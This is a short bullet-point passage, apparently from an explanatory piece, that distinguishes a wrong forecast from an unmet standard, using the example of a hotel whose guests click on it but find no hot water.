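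- **Is it a forecast or a standard?** If guests click less often than the critic predicted, the forecast was wrong. If they click but still have no hot water, the hotel has fallen short of a standard.
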